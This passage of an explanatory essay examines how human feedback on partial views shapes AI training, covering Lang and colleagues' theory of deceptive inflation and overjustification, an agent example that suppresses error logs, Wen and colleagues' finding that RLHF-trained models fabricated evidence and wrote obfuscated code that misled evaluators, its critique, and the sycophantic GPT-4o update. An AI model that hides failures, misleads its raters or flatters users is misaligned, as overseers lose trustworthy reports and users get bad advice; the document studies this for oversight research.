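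Lay people and experts scored the summaries differently on each of the four qualities, so different weights cannot fully explain their disagreement. But a different score for relevance need not be a mistake, because relevance is partly a matter of judgement. A football fan and an economist may want different facts from an article about a player's transfer. The experts agreed with each other least on relevance. Their agreement on factual accuracy was twice as high, so a lay score that differs from theirs on accuracy is better evidence of a mistake.

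Low agreement among experts can come from oversights as well as from differences in values. Two counsellors may disagree about an endorsement because it is subtle, just as two engineers may overlook different faults in a long report. Asking each expert to explain their judgement can help identify the cause. If one points to a sentence and the other says "I missed that", the disagreement came from an oversight. If both saw the sentence but only one considers it harmless, more evidence about its effects might settle the question, or the two may want different things from the answer.

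The right standard for judging a lay verdict also depends on what the verdict is for. Lay groups came close to professional fact-checkers when they judged news from its headline and opening, but both were trying to judge accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether ordinary people can follow instructions for taking a medicine should ask ordinary people, and has no reason to correct their answers towards an expert's. To check the dose in those instructions, the developer needs a pharmacist, even if many patients found the text helpful.

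## What does a model learn from approval given on a partial view?

Training a model on raters' approval makes it more likely to produce whatever they approved. If patients approve medicine instructions that contain a wrong dose, a pharmacist can still correct that text, but a model trained on the patients' approval can repeat the mistake in new answers. Raters can only reward what they see, so a model can gain approval by doing better work or by making the visible part look better.

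### A theory of feedback on a partial view

Lang and colleagues use their distinction between what an AI system did and what a rater observed to work out what training rewards. Let s be the full course of events, o the observation, such as a log file, and G(s) the value the rater would give the events if they knew all of them. The value the rater actually gives is an average over the events that could lie behind the observation:

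G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to events s′ after seeing o. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so its reward model learns G_obs, which is then used as if it were G.

When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a system does, this gives:

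Apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Training pushes up the apparent value. It can do this by raising the true value, but also by increasing the overestimation or reducing the underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both by comparing one policy (a system's way of choosing its actions) with another:

- Deceptive inflation means that a policy looks better than the alternative and raters overestimate it more. The definition covers effects on raters' beliefs and doesn't require the system to have intentions.
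- Overjustification means that raters underestimate a policy less, but its true value is lower because it wastes effort on display. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. This follows from the equation above, because a policy with a lower true value can have a higher apparent value only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

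The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the highest-scoring policy, and that a given event always produces the same observation. It also assumes that raters choose according to expected value, with some randomness. Real raters are less orderly, but Lang and colleagues expect that this won't improve the outcome.

### How approval can select the worse policy

Suppose one policy succeeds at 60% of its tasks and shows its failures openly. Another succeeds at only 50% but always leaves a clean log, and raters believe that a clean log means success 90% of the time. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

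| Measure | Open policy | Clean-log policy |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average underestimation | 0 | 0.05 |
| Apparent value | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The clean-log policy fails half the time. Raters value its result at 0.9 whether it fails or succeeds, though a failure is worth 0 and a success is worth 1. Approval therefore favours the worse policy by a wide margin.

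Adding raters widens the gap. If each rater independently approves a clean log 90% of the time, a majority of eleven will approve 99.97% of clean logs, including those from failed tasks. The open policy still gets approval for 60% of its tasks.

The raters may have been right about an earlier version, whose clean logs meant success 90% of the time, before training favoured behaviour that made clean logs less informative. Lang and colleagues show that perfectly rational raters who knew exactly how the current policy behaves would give correct feedback on average, even if they observed nothing. Such raters would value a clean log from this policy at 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but an organiser can move raters closer to it by investigating a sample of tasks in full. Of 40 clean logs, about 20 would turn out to come from failed tasks, and raters who learned this should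 stop preferring the clean-log policy.

### Hidden errors and unwanted detail

In Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log. In the first, the agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package, and it can choose to suppress error messages. If the log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped there or the second installation failed and the agent hid the error.

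In the paper's numbers, a failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs the user a further r points. A visible failure therefore scores −5. If the rater thinks a short log hides a failure with probability p, the short log scores −p(5 + r). Hiding errors earns more approval whenever:

p < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 5, honesty benefits the agent only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is at least 50% likely. In simulations, the agent switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

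Raters can also be too suspicious. If the second installation is unlikely to work, the agent's best choice is to stop after installing the driver. But a very suspicious rater will assume the short log hides a failure, so training leads the agent to attempt the second installation anyway and leave the error messages visible.

In the second example, a successful installation prints no message by default, but a failed one does. The agent can also print a long report of a success, which the user would rather not read, or skip the installation. The table uses invented values. The installation works 80% of the time, a success is worth 5 points, a failure is worth -1, and a long report takes 1 point off a success.

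| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks silence means success 30% of the time | Apparent value if the rater thinks silence means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default messages | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Install with a long report | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In this example, the agent learns to print reports that nobody wants if the rater is sceptical (overjustification) and to do nothing if the rater is trusting (deceptive inflation). No level of trust makes the best behaviour look best, because skipping the installation produces the same silence as a successful one without the risk of a visible failure. Changing how much raters trust the agent therefore cannot solve the problem unless they also see more of what it does.

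### Modelling what raters believed

If developers know what raters saw and believed, they can try to work backwards from the feedback to what the raters value. In the clean-log example, suppose the open policy's results have shown that raters value a success at 1 and a visible failure at 0. Raters score a clean log at 0.9, and the developers know that they believe it means success 90% of the time. If h is the value of a hidden failure:

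0.9 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × h

So h is 0, and the developers can now value each task by its actual outcome. The clean-log policy averages 0.5 and correctly ranks below the open policy. This works only if the training software can tell which clean-log tasks failed, as Lang and colleagues assume.

The correction is sensitive to the estimate of what raters believe. If the developers think raters believe a clean log means success 80% of the time, they will calculate h as 0.5. Hidden failures then get half the credit of a success, the clean-log policy averages 0.75, and training still selects it. The true figure in this example is 90%, and any estimate below 87.5% leads to the wrong choice. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if the feedback is otherwise sufficient, but how small the errors must be depends on the case.

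Even a perfect estimate is sometimes not enough. If raters had scored only clean logs, the developers would have one equation with two unknowns, the value of a success and the value of a hidden failure. A value of 1 for a success and 0 for a hidden failure would fit, but so would 0 and 9, which would train the system to fail silently. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined.

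The researchers compared ordinary training with training that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four simulated versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. The rater was also simulated, so its beliefs were known exactly.

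*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, the broader qualities a person cares about, because a real rater does not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer commands. It cites an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

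In this version, a rater's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they value it. Someone who has not seen page 31 of the flood report might believe the report is accurate and readable. Their high score is then evidence of how much they value accuracy and readability, even though the report is inaccurate. The same approach covers raters who see everything but lack the expertise to judge it, such as a lay rater reading a mathematical proof.

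Lang and Forré's method works only if the model of the rater is adequate. One requirement is that raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If raters always believed that a report was as accurate as it was readable, it would be impossible to tell from their scores how much they valued each quality. Lang and Forré call a model "complete" when no such ambiguity remains.

Second, the model must be able to represent the rater's actual values and beliefs. It can use different concepts from the rater's, but it must "cover" the true model of the rater, meaning that it can express any combination of values and feedback the true model allows. A complete model that does this can replace the true one.

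Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain many human concepts. They call this idea preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. The proposal would be hard to put into practice because raters have different beliefs.

### An experiment with people and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models, now long out of date, and asked people to evaluate outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

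In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the story but had only three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

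The training signal came from sources other than these evaluators. For the stories, the researchers trained two models, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements in Khan and colleagues' debate study. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely as one person's verdicts matched another's.

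| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements from the debate study | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

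Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely increased. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't affect the comparison. With one of the story models, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Laziness does not explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates also rose for most individuals, including nine of the ten programmers.

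The trained story models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, whereas the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward had caused the misleading behaviour.

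Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the reward models for the story task never received the story, so those models could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story. According to GPT-4o, that was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When the model couldn't determine the answer, it could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

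Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the Arena-based reward model. They then switched to a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the new language model or the new instructions stopped the decline even without it.

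In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story deliberately, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper mentions neither choice. The judges in Khan's study had not read the stories either, but they had a tool for checking quotations. The reward models lacked this tool, so invented quotations could go unpenalized.

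The experiment is informative here partly because the reward model could not see the story. Training against it produced arguments that also misled people who could look at the story for three minutes. The critique shows that this need not happen when the judge has the full text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, however, so the critique does not show how people would respond to the corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue more convincingly for its remaining wrong answers.

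The programming result has faced less scrutiny. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain the programming model to check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

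Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case of a product becoming sycophantic followed an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

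The update included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users usually rate an answer after seeing all of it but before seeing its consequences. If the model responds enthusiastically to a user's plan to quit their job, the user can approve the answer at once but may need months to find out whether it was good advice.

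Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy either. The company released the update because users liked it, despite the experts' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

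The trial with users was a weak check on this kind of fault because, like the new reward signal, it measured what users liked soon after reading an answer. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial based on their preferences. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so their doubts were more informative than their small number might suggest.

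OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

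OpenAI therefore established that the update was more sycophantic and that its checks had missed this, but not how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed. It would have had to compare versions of the same update trained with and without the signal, and its account does not mention such a test.
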